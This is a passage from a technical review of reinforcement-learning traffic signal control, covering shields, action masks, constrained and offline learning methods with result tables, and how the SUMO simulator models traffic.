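The same reasoning applies to signals. Suppose the rules limit any red light to 120 seconds, and a side street has been red for 90. The controller tries to switch from the main-road green to a third phase, which includes a pedestrian crossing and lasts at least 24 seconds. With a clearance interval of 5.6 seconds before and after that phase, the side street would stay red for at least another 35.2 seconds, or 125.2 in total. The switch breaks no rule at the time, but a shield would block it once the side street had been red for more than 84.8 seconds.

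Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A "preemptive" shield gives the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, which amounts to a mask with lookahead. A "post-posed" shield lets the controller choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The safety layer in Lemgo was a simple post-posed shield.

When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the program still has to score the action the controller originally chose. It can penalize that action or give it the reward that the substitute earned. Giving it the substitute's reward does nothing to discourage unsafe choices. A penalty discourages them but doesn't guarantee that they disappear from the finished policy, so in both cases the shield has to stay on after training. A mask should stay on too. Huang and Ontañón found that controllers trained with a mask still behaved usefully without it, but useful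 behaviour in their test environment is a much lower standard than never cutting short a pedestrian green.

The 2017 experiments covered robots on a grid, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. In the car experiment, the unshielded controller still crashed into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster.

The guarantee holds only while the surroundings behave as the engineer's model allows. The model can be almost exact for lamps and timers, because the controller sets them itself. Traffic is much harder to model. If the model allows more vehicles to arrive than the intersection can serve, no sequence of actions is certain to keep every queue short, so the algorithm would find no safe states to protect. A shield can therefore guarantee a minimum green time, but it can't guarantee that queues never spill back unless the engineer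 also assumes a limit on demand.

### Petri-net constraints

In *Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Sachweh, Haritz and Liebig (2024) wrote the rules as a Petri net, a type of diagram engineers already use to describe industrial processes. It consists of places that hold tokens and transitions that move the tokens. A transition can happen only if all the places leading into it hold enough tokens.

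Their simulated four-way junction has four pairs of lanes and a single "safe" token. Turning a pair green uses up the token, and turning that pair red returns it. A second pair therefore can't turn green until the first has turned red. The researchers built this rule into the Q-learning update, so their controller considers only actions that the net permits. They compared it with an ordinary deep Q-learning controller that had a wrapper to replace illegal choices with a neutral action. The table shows the two best controllers of each kind after 15 million training steps, and two simple cycling plans. Waiting times are in the simulation's own units.

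| | Choices that broke the rule | Average wait | Highest average wait in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri net in the learning rule | 0% and 0% | 6.6 and 6.9 | 26.0 and 25.4 |
| Ordinary deep Q-learning with wrapper | 35% and 39% | 7.2 and 7.6 | 26.3 and 30.8 |
| Cycling plans | 0% and 0% | 17.2 and 24.5 | 62.6 and 112.7 |

The 35% and 39% are attempted violations, which the wrapper blocked, so neither controller ever gave two pairs of lanes green together. The controllers' rewards counted only waiting time, with no penalty for illegal requests. The figures illustrate well why a shield has to stay on, but they are little evidence of how often a controller with such a penalty would break the rule.

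The waiting times are only modest evidence for the constrained controller, whose best average was about 9% lower than that of the best ordinary controller. The large gap between it and the cycling plans is hard to interpret because their runs ended after an average of 133 and 395 of a possible 1,000 steps, while the learning controllers nearly always reached the end.

Sachweh and colleagues argue that shields need full advance knowledge of the dangerous states, whereas a Petri net may already exist and software can check it for errors. But someone still has to put the right rules in the net. Their net has no yellow or all-red interval, so the 0% means only that two lane pairs were never green at once. A standard controller would insert the missing intervals, but you couldn't tell from the Petri net that they were missing.

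### SafeLight's left-turn rules

In their SafeLight experiments, Du and colleagues found more collisions under ordinary RL than under fixed-time control, and went on to test several ways of preventing them. A safety model checks each of the controller's choices against rules taken from US guidelines on left turns. Under one rule, a "permitted" left turn, made through gaps in oncoming traffic, is unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of that traffic (the speed that 85% of vehicles don't exceed) is above 45 mph. Drivers turning left should then wait for a "protected" phase, in which oncoming traffic has a red light.

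The most direct version, SafeLight-Act, draws on residual learning, a robotics technique that combines a learned action with one from a hand-designed controller. If the RL controller proposes a signal setting with an unsafe permitted left turn, the safety model turns that left-turn light red and leaves the rest unchanged. Du and colleagues warn that frequent corrections may make training unstable, although the corrections in their experiments were occasional and did little harm.

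The other versions try to teach the rules to the controller. SafeLight-Loss adds a term to the error that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \lambda_1 \left[Q_{\text{target}} - Q(s,a)\right]^2 + \lambda_2 D$$

The first part is the usual difference between the controller's estimate and the value suggested by its latest experience. $D$ measures how far the controller's preferences among actions differ from those the rules recommend, and it is zero when the chosen action is safe. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each part matters. SafeLight-R puts $D$ in the reward instead:

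$$\tilde{R} = R + \lambda D$$

Here $\lambda$ must be negative for the extra term to act as a penalty. The researchers also tried including the rules' output in the network's state input, but this brought no clear benefit.

The table adds these versions and two older methods to the earlier comparison. That comparison used simulated drivers programmed to drive recklessly and averaged results over ten runs on an invented intersection.

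| Controller | Average delay | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| RL without safety rules | 10.7 | 24.5 |
| SafeLight-Loss | 13.1 | 3.8 |
| SafeLight-Act | 16.6 | 0.2 |
| SafeLight-R | 16.6 | 0.0 |
| Older method, weighted sum of rewards | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| Older method, weighted sum of Q-values | 25.5 | 7.3 |
| Fixed-time | 27.4 | 7.0 |

SafeLight-Act and SafeLight-R removed nearly all the collisions. They had about 39% less delay than the fixed-time signal, but 55% more than RL without safety rules. In other tests, SafeLight-Act had 94% fewer collisions than RL without safety rules on an invented intersection and 86% fewer on a model of a real one in Cologne.

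SafeLight-Act was designed to prevent every left-turn collision, but some still happened because its rules didn't cover vehicles that enter on yellow. SafeLight-R avoided some of the collisions that SafeLight-Act caused, so a penalty may sometimes teach a controller more caution than the written rule requires. But SafeLight-Act's rate of 0.2 collisions per run means two collisions in ten runs, against none for SafeLight-R, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

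### Hard rules and penalties

SafeLight-R did well after training, but a penalty gives weaker protection while the controller is still learning. If one of four phases is always forbidden, the signal that makes 36 random decisions an hour will pick it about nine times an hour, however large the penalty. Over 100 hours of training, that makes about 900 forbidden choices, all of which a mask would prevent. In a simulator those choices hurt nobody, so this matters much less for a policy that engineers train in simulation and freeze before installation.

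The size of the penalty is also hard to get right. Suppose the reward counts vehicle-seconds of delay, and the penalty for cutting short a pedestrian green is 100. The best-scoring policy then cuts the green short whenever doing so saves 150 vehicle-seconds. A penalty of 10,000 exceeds that saving, but a few early penalties could then outweigh everything the controller has learned about delay. A neural network also uses the same parameters for many states, so heavy penalties for switching too early can make it underestimate the value of switching in states where switching is legal.

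Experiments confirm this difficulty. Du and colleagues found that the older method, which uses a weighted sum of rewards, worked well when the signal followed a fixed cycle but failed to keep collisions low when the controller could choose any phase. In Huang and Ontañón's environment, controllers penalized for invalid actions did worse as the number of invalid actions grew, and sometimes had difficulty earning even a first reward, while masking continued to work well.

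Penalties are still useful for harms that come in degrees. A rule can require yellow to last 3.6 seconds, but no obvious line separates an acceptable queue from an unacceptable one. A sensible design would put the lamp sequence and minimum times in a mask and leave delay, stops and perhaps hard braking to the reward.

### Hard constraints in recent work

Several signal controllers from 2025 and 2026 use this division. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) masked actions to enforce the full eight-phase structure of a standard American controller, including its barriers, minimum greens and clearance intervals. On a simulated intersection, their controller reduced delay by 11% to 32% compared with actuated control, depending on the movement. The comparison is stronger than most because they optimised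 the actuated signal for the same traffic. But the intersection was invented and had no right turns, and the simulation used SUMO's default driver settings.

*Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar mask for signals along a corridor. During a minimum green, yellow or red clearance, the only available action is to continue. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), each signal chooses among eight non-conflicting phases, with a fixed 5-second clearance interval between them. Movements that are green in both the old and the new phase stay green, so they lose no time. *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025) also uses a mask to coordinate signals, with a separate module deciding which phases each signal may choose from.

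In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), the order of phases is fixed, and the controller chooses only the length of each green, between 15 and 60 seconds. Hard rules can also help when a controller moves to conditions it didn't train in. Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found this in *Sim2Signal* when they added a shield at deployment on networks with restricted phase changes. Masking has also been used on a real road, in an RL system that sets speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee.

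### Harm within the rules

A controller can follow all these rules and still cause long queues and spillback. If a two-phase signal allows greens of 15 to 60 seconds, each followed by a 3-second yellow, the controller can give one road 15 seconds and the other 60, which leaves the first road with green for 19% of the cycle. The lane in the earlier queue example needs about 39%. At 19%, its queue would reach an intersection 200 metres upstream in under four and a half minutes.

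Some masked controllers performed badly early in training in Lemgo, despite following these rules. Their reward dropped sharply, in the worst case to about −10,500 per episode, compared with about −1,800 by the end. The version with a safety layer had no such drop, and Müller and Sabatelli couldn't explain the difference. On a live street, a controller that its designers describe as safe at all times would have caused hours of long queues during those episodes.

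A trained controller can also make some people wait longer without making any illegal signal changes. In one traffic pattern tested by Kwesiga and colleagues, two left turns with only 60 vehicles an hour each had slightly more delay than under actuated control, because they contributed little to the total. With the same mask, a controller trained on a single traffic pattern did worse than actuated control on two busy movements when the pattern changed substantially.

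Engineers can write further rules against such harms. A limit on red time is easy to enforce and stops a side street from waiting forever, though it doesn't ensure the green is long enough. Rules about queues are harder to enforce because queues depend on how much traffic arrives. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) built a shield that balances queues between the two roads at a junction. It weighs the imbalance against a fixed penalty for overriding the controller, and it regularly updates its estimates of arriving traffic. In a SUMO model of part of Helsinki, they blocked a highway to divert traffic onto smaller roads. Shields at six junctions cut total waiting time by orders of magnitude.

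The comparison favoured the shield, since the controllers it corrected were conventional ones that didn't adapt to the diversion. Pranger and colleagues left tests with deep RL for later. This type of shield also lacks the firm guarantee, because it allows a long queue when the penalty for overriding the controller is higher. When they used it to favour buses, waiting times fell for buses but rose for traffic as a whole.

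Adding rules can also worsen performance, because a tight mask may exclude the best policy. In Lemgo, adding the driver-stress rules made the total reward about 6% worse than with the safety mask alone. Müller and Sabatelli had rejected a fixed order of phases for a similar reason. When far more traffic comes from the west than from the east, a controller that can skip straight to a west-only green clears it faster. But the total reward doesn't fully reflect a rule's effects. The driver-stress rules also cut the longest pedestrian wait from 18.7 to 14.8 seconds, which barely changed the reward because it gave pedestrians so little weight. Before adopting such a rule, a city could train controllers with and without it in a simulator and compare the waits for each group of road users.

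## Can the cost of live experiments be kept within limits?

A signal controller can obey every rule in its mask and still give travellers worse journeys for months while it learns. Most researchers avoid this by freezing the policy before installation. The controller in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, for example, was trained on simulated 24-hour days, and its policy did not change afterwards. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes between simulated and live training for RL in general. Exploration in a simulator can break safety rules without causing harm, but a controller that learns while operating a real system has to respect them throughout training.

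Researchers have tried setting explicit limits on the harm from live experiments, but these are hard to enforce while the controller is still learning. They have also tried checking each experiment against a trusted controller, or learning from recorded data before going live. Both methods reduce the harm, sometimes by a lot, but don't cap it.

### A limit on expected cost

The standard way to state a limit is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds a second score, the cost, to the usual reward. For a signal, the cost might be the number of minutes per hour in which a queue blocks the intersection upstream. The controller then has to

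$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $d$ is the limit. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the traffic that might reach the signal under that policy.

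Because the limit applies to an average, it allows some very bad hours. Ignoring the discount, suppose the limit $d$ is 2 minutes of spillback per hour. A policy that causes 20 minutes of spillback in one hour out of ten, and none in the other nine, meets the limit exactly. An engineer who cares more about bad hours could instead assign a cost of 1 to every hour with over five minutes of spillback and 0 to every other hour. The expected cost per hour is then the probability of a bad hour.

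Most algorithms handle the constraint by moving it into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ (lambda) is the price, in reward, of one unit of cost. For any fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary RL with a penalty, since the controller collects $r - \lambda c$ at each step. But the engineer no longer has to guess the right penalty, because the algorithm adjusts it during training:

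$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big)$$

Suppose the limit is 2 minutes, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and the step size $\beta$ is 0.5. The first one-hour episode has 12 minutes of spillback, so $\lambda$ rises to 5. The second has 8 minutes, and $\lambda$ rises to 8. Once the controller reduces spillback to 1 minute, $\lambda$ falls to 7.5. Over many episodes, $\lambda$ should settle near the lowest value that keeps the policy within the limit.

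On a live street, drivers would have sat through 20 minutes of spillback in the first two hours, although the limit allowed only 4 minutes. The penalty rises only after the controller has exceeded the limit, so the method learns from its violations. Starting with a high penalty would reduce violations, but Kushwaha and colleagues note that it can also make learning very slow. They add that most of the theory covers only the final policy. Guarantees during training usually need further assumptions, such as a safe policy to start from.

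The algorithm also has to estimate costs, and its early estimates are poor. Satheesh and Powell (2025), in *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control*, set limits on how long a light could stay green and how often the controller could skip a phase or a light. They point out that an existing algorithm adjusts the multiplier using estimates that can be unstable or wrong until the policy matures, so they trained a separate network to predict the cost directly. In simulations with three real-world traffic datasets, their controller did 10% to 13% better on average than three other RL methods. However, a mask could enforce all their limits exactly, from the first decision, because the limits concern only what the signal does. A CMDP is more useful for costs that also depend on traffic, such as spillback.

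Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, comes closer to safety during training. It starts from a policy that meets the limit and takes only small steps that it predicts will stay within it. Predictions can be wrong, so the guarantee includes an allowance:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The number $\delta$ limits the size of each step, and $\epsilon$ is the largest expected change in cost, across all states, from using the new policy instead of the old one to choose a single action. With $\delta$ = 0.01 and $\gamma$ = 0.9, the allowed overshoot is about 13 times $\epsilon$. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 it is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$, so the guarantee is very loose for a controller that looks far ahead. Actual overshoots may be much smaller.

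### A bound on the probability of harm

A limit on the average does little to limit what happens in any particular hour. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) instead bounds the probability that a single run breaks a safety rule. The bound applies to any new policy that stays close to a base policy, which must already be fairly safe.

The first task is to measure the base policy's risk by running it many times. If its true probability of a violation in each run is $p$, the chance of $N$ clean runs in a row, meaning runs without a violation, is $(1-p)^N$. Showing with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most 1% therefore takes 299 clean runs. If a run is one weekday peak hour, that is about 60 weeks of observation before any learning starts. Cloete and colleagues used about 10,000 runs and a much higher confidence level, which was practical because they used a simulator.

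The new policy may then make any action at most $k$ times as likely as it was under the base policy. Each decision can multiply the probability of a given bad sequence of events by no more than $k$. Over a run of $T$ decisions, this gives

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{base}} \times k^T$$

During training, the program replaces each proposed policy with the nearest one that stays within the bound $k$, and runs only that version. The bound therefore applies during training as well as to the finished policy.

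The exponent makes the bound rise quickly with $k$. In the researchers' test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal in at most 21 steps without entering a hazard. The base policy's risk was at most 0.9%. With $k$ = 1.25, the bound on the new policy's risk is already close to 100%, too high to be useful. With $k$ = 1.12 it is about 10%, but the robot reached its goal only 2.1% sooner. The true risk was much lower than the bound. For a policy trained under the restriction, 1,000 test runs supported a limit on the risk of about 2.5%, even at $k$ = 100.

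For a signal that makes 360 decisions an hour, keeping the bound within ten times the base policy's risk would limit $k$ to 1.0064. An action that the base policy takes 50% of the time could rise only to 50.3%, which leaves almost no room for learning. If the controller chose a new timing plan every five minutes, $T$ would be 12 and $k$ could be 1.21. Cloete and colleagues also reduced the number of decisions per second, by a factor of ten.

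Traffic adds two more problems. The base policy has to choose at random among several actions, because an action it never takes stays forbidden however large $k$ is. A fixed-time plan always takes the same action, so a city that runs one couldn't use it as the base policy. The bound also assumes that the surroundings stay the same, so a new shopping centre would invalidate the 60 weeks of observation.

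### Checking each decision against a reference policy

*Reference RL* (Lu, Hegyi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that has no such guarantee but requires far less. It can use almost any trusted conventional controller, including a fixed-time plan. The signal runs four phases in a fixed order, and the only decision is how long the next green should last.

1. The learning controller reads the queue on each lane and the wait of the vehicle at the front. It then draws a green time at random from its current policy.
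2. The reference policy proposes a green time for the same situation.
3. A neural network estimates the value of each proposal, meaning the total future reward. If the learner's proposal scores at least as high as the reference, the signal uses it.
4. Otherwise the learner draws again. After ten failed draws, the signal uses the reference policy's green time.

The network in step 3 learns from the green times that the signal actually ran. It is separate from the networks that train the policy, and Lu and colleagues found that this separation made progress more stable.

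For example, suppose the side road at one intersection is about to get a green light. The fixed-time plan gives it 23 seconds, and the network assigns that a value of 50. The learner draws 9 seconds (value 41) and then 71 seconds (value 46), and the program rejects both because their values are below 50. The third draw is 31 seconds (value 52), so the signal uses it. If none of ten draws had reached 50, the side road would have had its usual 23 seconds.

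The reference takes over when all ten of the learner's draws score below it. This happens about 60% of the time if 5% of the learner's draws score at least as high as the reference, and less than 3% of the time if 30% do. The learner therefore takes control gradually as its policy improves, and the engineer doesn't need to set a schedule.

The filter may also preserve mistakes. If the network wrongly estimates the value of a 40-second green as below the reference, the signal won't run it, so the network gets no direct data to correct the error. Data from similar green times may still correct the estimate.

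### Three reference policies

Lu and colleagues tested three reference policies. The simplest is a fixed-time plan from Webster's formula, a standard tool for choosing the cycle length $C$:

$$C = \frac{1.5L + 5}{1 - Y}$$

$L$ is the lost time per cycle. To find $Y$, the engineer takes the busiest lane in each phase, divides its traffic by the most it could carry on permanent green, and adds the results. Four phases with 5 seconds of lost time each give $L$ = 20 seconds. The cycle should then last 70 seconds if $Y$ = 0.5 and 117 seconds if $Y$ = 0.7.

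The adaptive Webster policy uses the same formula but regularly recalculates from recent traffic counts. The back-pressure policy compares the traffic waiting to enter an intersection with the traffic on the roads leading out of it. A phase has high pressure if many vehicles are waiting and the road ahead is clear. The original method gives green to the phase with the highest pressure, which makes the order hard for drivers to predict. Lu and colleagues used a version that keeps the phases in a fixed order and divides a 120-second cycle among them according to pressure.

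They ran the method on an invented corridor with three signals and on a model of part of Yangzhou, China, with seven signals. Training lasted 5,000 one-hour episodes. The table shows averages per episode, with total waiting time converted to vehicle-hours.

| Network and reference policy | Vehicles served, first 20 episodes | Vehicles served, after training | Waiting, first 20 episodes | Waiting, after training |
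|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, none | 2,818 | 6,610 | 215 | 141 |
| Corridor, fixed-time | 5,703 | 6,640 | 171 | 139 |
| Corridor, adaptive Webster | 5,664 | 6,774 | 156 | 134 |
| Corridor, back-pressure | 5,854 | 6,810 | 148 | 133 |
| Yangzhou, none | 11,200 | 13,382 | 678 | 286 |
| Yangzhou, fixed-time | 11,758 | 13,734 | 518 | 248 |
| Yangzhou, adaptive Webster | 12,036 | 13,812 | 500 | 239 |
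| Yangzhou, back-pressure | 12,713 | 13,831 | 412 | 241 |

The reference policies greatly improved early performance. With back-pressure as the reference, the corridor served twice as many vehicles in the first 20 episodes as it did with no reference, and waiting in Yangzhou was 39% lower. The finished policies were also at least as good as the one trained without a reference, so the filter doesn't seem to have limited the learner to imitating the reference policies.

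But without the RL experiment, a city would have kept using the reference policy, not an untrained RL controller. A comparison method called jump-start learning gives a rough idea of the waiting under that policy, because in Yangzhou the conventional policy, back-pressure, made nearly all of the method's decisions in the first 20 episodes. Waiting was 322 vehicle-hours per episode under back-pressure and 412 under Reference RL. That is 28% more, or an extra 90 vehicle-hours for every hour of learning.

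The loss can last a long time. In Yangzhou, the learner overtook the fixed-time plan after 20 episodes, adaptive Webster after 400 and back-pressure after about 1,000. If each episode were one weekday peak hour, that would take four weeks, a year and a half, and almost four years. A city with a good adaptive system therefore has less reason to let its signals learn on the street than one with an outdated fixed-time plan. The finished policy produced about 25% less waiting than the runs in which back-pressure made most of the decisions, but traffic would have to stay similar for years before the city gained from it.

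### Random estimates at the start

The filter is least reliable at the start of training, when the city most needs it. The network that compares the two green times starts with random parameters, so it can't yet distinguish good proposals from bad ones. If its estimates were pure noise, the reference would score higher than all ten draws in only one of every 11 decisions on average, and the learner's choice would replace it in the other 91%. Real errors would follow some pattern, such as overrating every long green, but they could be just as harmful.

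Lu and colleagues recognised this problem and tested two remedies. The first is pretraining, in which the comparison network first learns from records of the reference policy at work. The second combines their method with jump-start learning, which Uchendu and colleagues proposed in 2022. A guide policy, here the reference policy, controls the first part of each episode, and the learner controls the rest. Whenever the learner's score beats a set standard, the guide's part shrinks by a fixed number of seconds, until the learner controls the whole episode. The learner therefore takes over orderly traffic instead of queues left by its own early errors.

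The table shows the first ten episodes on the corridor, as vehicles served and vehicle-hours of waiting.

| Reference policy | Reference RL alone | With pretraining | With jump start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 5,484 and 174 | 5,548 and 182 | 5,948 and 173 |
| Adaptive Webster | 5,432 and 159 | 6,156 and 154 | 6,729 and 156 |
| Back-pressure | 5,576 and 153 | 6,721 and 139 | 6,527 and 134 |

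Pretraining worked well with back-pressure, raising the number of vehicles served by 21% and cutting waiting by 9%. With the fixed-time plan it barely helped, and waiting rose by 5%. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the records contained only one signal plan, so the network had no examples of the effects of other green times. This is a problem for cities with fixed-time signals, whose records would have the same gap.

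The jump start let more vehicles through with all three reference policies, but waiting fell noticeably only with back-pressure. Part of the improvement comes from postponing exploration, since the learner has to take control eventually. When Lu and colleagues ran jump-start learning on its own in the corridor, performance dropped repeatedly during training, which they attribute to the method's handover schedule. They report no such damage to the final results when they combined it with Reference RL.

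Even with both remedies, the method sets no limit on delay. Its reward counts queued vehicles and vehicles served, so a green time could pass the filter while making pedestrians wait longer. Lu and colleagues designed the method for training on real streets, to avoid simulator errors, but tested it only in SUMO. They considered field experiments too difficult because of safety, efficiency and the concerns of traffic authorities. Each corridor episode started with an empty network, so no learner had to clear queues left over from an earlier bad hour.

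### Learning from recorded signals

Offline RL avoids experiments during training by learning from records of what an existing signal did and what happened next. Most cities' records are poorly suited to this because they contain traffic counts but not delays or queue lengths, so the algorithm has no reward to learn from.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Fully Data-Driven Approach for Realistic Traffic Signal Control*, used traffic theory to estimate the missing rewards. They collected a week of data from a 17-lane intersection in Zhuzhou, China, where cameras cover about 150 metres of each approach. Their model assumes that within each signal cycle vehicles arrive at one steady rate, queue on red, and leave the queue at another steady rate on green. They fitted both rates to the camera counts to estimate how far each queue extended beyond the camera's view and how long the vehicles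 waited. In simulation, where the true delays were known, the estimates closely matched them.

The harder problem is estimating the value of actions that never occur in the records. In the earlier Q-learning example, a reward of −90 and a best-rated next action worth −100 gave an estimate of −180. Suppose the network also assigns a value of −20 to a 90-second green in the next state, although no signal in the records ran one. The algorithm picks this as the best action, so the estimate becomes −90 + 0.9 × (−20) = −108. Further updates spread this mistake to earlier states.

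An offline algorithm can't correct the wrong estimate by trying the 90-second green, as a controller learning on a live street eventually would. Taking the maximum of the estimates makes the error worse, because it favours whichever actions the network overrates.

Li and colleagues kept their policy close to the recorded one. If $\mu$ is the policy that produced the records, their objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \Big( r_t - \kappa\, f\Big(\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)}\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

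The ratio is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the recorded policy, much as in SPoRt, but here a large ratio is penalized rather than forbidden. The method uses $f(x) = x - 1$. If the recorded policy took an action 10% of the time and the new one takes it 40% of the time, the ratio is 4 and the penalty is $3\kappa$, where $\kappa$ (kappa) sets how much weight caution gets. The method trains only on recorded actions and copies those with better estimated results more often.

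The table shows average total delay over seven simulated days, in the researchers' units.

| Controller | Total delay |
|---|---|
| Fixed-time plan | 6,256 |
| Existing adaptive control, tuned by experts | 4,612 |
| Imitation of the records | 4,659 |
| Li and colleagues' offline method | 4,526 |
| Online RL algorithm trained on fixed records | 8,408 |

The controller in the last row started by imitating the records, then continued with an algorithm meant for live learning, and ended up with 34% more delay than the fixed-time plan. The researchers' method had 28% less delay than the fixed-time plan but only 2% less than the adaptive control that already ran the intersection. On one of the seven days, simple imitation even beat the researchers' method. A policy that has to stay close to a good controller can't be expected to improve on it much.

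Li and colleagues call their approach simulator-free, but its training records came from the SUMO simulator. Seven days of real data were too few, so they used those data to train an imitation policy, which they ran for 100 days in a simulated copy of the intersection. They trained the learning algorithm only on the resulting records and also ran the final tests in SUMO. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a city's own records would be enough. At one sample every five minutes, a month of records contains only about 8,600 examples.

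Other offline methods address different weaknesses in the data. *DataLight* (2023) reports learning good policies from small datasets and from the cyclical records that ordinary signals produce. Li and colleagues object that it relied on detailed measurements available only in a simulator. When they retrained it on their coarser data, its delay was about 1% higher than their own method's. *OffLight* (2024) handles records from signals that ran under several policies, which an algorithm could easily confuse. Its travel times were up to 7.8% shorter than those of other offline methods.

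### From records to live learning

A policy trained offline can also be a starting point for learning on the street. In *Traffic Signal Control Using Lightweight Transformers*, Huang, Wu and Boulet (2023) were concerned that an undertrained controller could cause serious congestion early on. They used a decision transformer, a network that learns from recorded sequences of situations, actions and the total reward still to come. In use, the network receives a high total as its target and outputs the action it has learned to match with that total.

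Once the signal is running, the program adjusts only a small part of the network. It keeps the best recorded runs in memory and replaces the worst of them with each new run. With this extra training, the controller did up to 42.6% better than the best of the RL methods trained entirely by trial and error. In most scenarios it had beaten them even before the extra training. But the researchers' records came from one conventional controller and one RL controller, and few cities have records from an RL controller.

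Lu and colleagues cite earlier research in which controllers trained offline on recorded data became noticeably worse when they started learning online. Exploration leads these controllers to try actions that the records didn't cover, where their estimates are least reliable. For this reason, Lu and colleagues pretrained only the network that compares green times, not the ones that train the policy.

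Human supervision might catch some of these failures. *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) describes a way to choose among several offline policies, or adjust one, based on both the reward a policy earns and how much a person disagrees with its actions. The traffic test was again a simulation using data from Hangzhou.

### Imitating industrial controllers

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *GuideLight*, trained an RL controller to behave like the systems that cities already buy. The systems it learns from include SCATS, a widely used adaptive system that sets signal timings by rules. The RL controller learns partly by copying their cycle lengths, on tasks that gradually get harder, and partly by trial and error in a simulator. In use, it needs only traffic counts, and its cycles get longer as traffic grows, as engineers expect.

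Each decision can lengthen or shorten a green by 5 seconds or leave it alone, and a mask keeps the whole cycle between a minimum and a maximum. This would suit live learning, since Abdulhai and colleagues wanted exploration on the street to proceed in small steps, but small steps limit only how fast the timing changes. Three decisions in a row could cut a 30-second green to 15 seconds, and the cycle limits would not prevent this if another phase gained the same amount of time. A city that let such a controller learn on the street would also need to limit how far each green could drift from the existing plan.

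## How does a simulator such as SUMO stand in for the street?

None of these methods removes the harm of learning on a live street, and their developers tested nearly all of them in a simulator, usually SUMO. *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Müller, Rangras and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which over 70% of the papers on deep RL for traffic signals used SUMO.

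The German Aerospace Center (DLR) began developing SUMO with a computing institute in Cologne in 2000 and has offered it free of charge since 2001. In *SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility)*, Krajzewicz, Hertkorn and colleagues (2002) complained that researchers couldn't inspect the driver models inside commercial simulators or add their own ideas to them. They wanted an open program that anyone could extend, and listed "intelligent traffic lights" among the additions they hoped for.

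### What goes into a scenario

SUMO needs a road network and a set of routes. The network lists every lane, its speed limit, the lanes it leads to, and who has right of way at each junction. Most users generate the network with a companion program that converts maps from sources such as OpenStreetMap and fills in missing values by rules of thumb.

Those rules can also generate the signal timings. Krajzewicz and colleagues explained that the real timings aren't available for every junction, so their software made up plausible ones from the priority of the roads or the traffic on them. Beating these made-up timings is weak evidence that an RL controller would improve on the ones a city uses.

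SUMO represents traffic demand as a set of vehicles, each with a type, a departure time and a route through the network. Its tools can derive routes from a table of trips between districts, the percentage of vehicles turning each way at a junction, or vehicle counts from wire loops in the road. A researcher can also specify a random flow. For 700 vehicles an hour, SUMO would have a 19.4% chance of adding a vehicle each second.

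Signal programs and detectors are optional inputs. A simulated loop detector counts vehicles at one point, as a real one does, and a lane-area detector measures the queue along a stretch of road, much like a camera.

### One second of simulated traffic

Time advances in steps, by default of one second. SUMO goes through roughly the same sequence in each:

1. It carries out commands from any outside program, such as a new set of lamp colours.
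2. It switches the signals that run on their own timing plans and are due to change.
3. It calculates a safe speed for every vehicle.
4. It decides who has right of way at each junction and moves the vehicles.
5. Vehicles change lanes.
6. New vehicles enter where there is room for them.
7. It updates the detectors and advances the clock.

### The Krauss car-following rule

Step 3 uses a rule from Stefan Krauss's work in the late 1990s. A driver may go only as fast as would still allow a stop behind the vehicle ahead if that vehicle braked. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, give a simple version:

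$$v_{\text{safe}} = V + \frac{g - V\tau}{\dfrac{v+V}{2b} + \tau}$$

Here $v$ is the driver's own speed, $V$ is the leader's speed, $g$ is the gap between the two vehicles, $\tau$ (tau) is the driver's reaction time and $b$ is the braking rate. The gap excludes the small space that drivers keep even when stationary.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 15 m, a reaction time of 1 second and a braking rate of 4.5 m/s², SUMO's default for cars. The leader covers 10 m in one reaction time, which leaves the follower 5 m to spare. Braking to a stop from the average of the two speeds takes 2.2 seconds, and adding the reaction time gives 3.2 seconds. Dividing the spare 5 m by 3.2 seconds gives an extra 1.6 m/s, so the follower's safe speed is about 11.6 m/s. If the gap were exactly 10 m, the safe speed would equal the leader's speed.

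The car may not be able to reach its safe speed, or may not be allowed to. SUMO therefore takes the lowest of three speeds and then subtracts a random amount:

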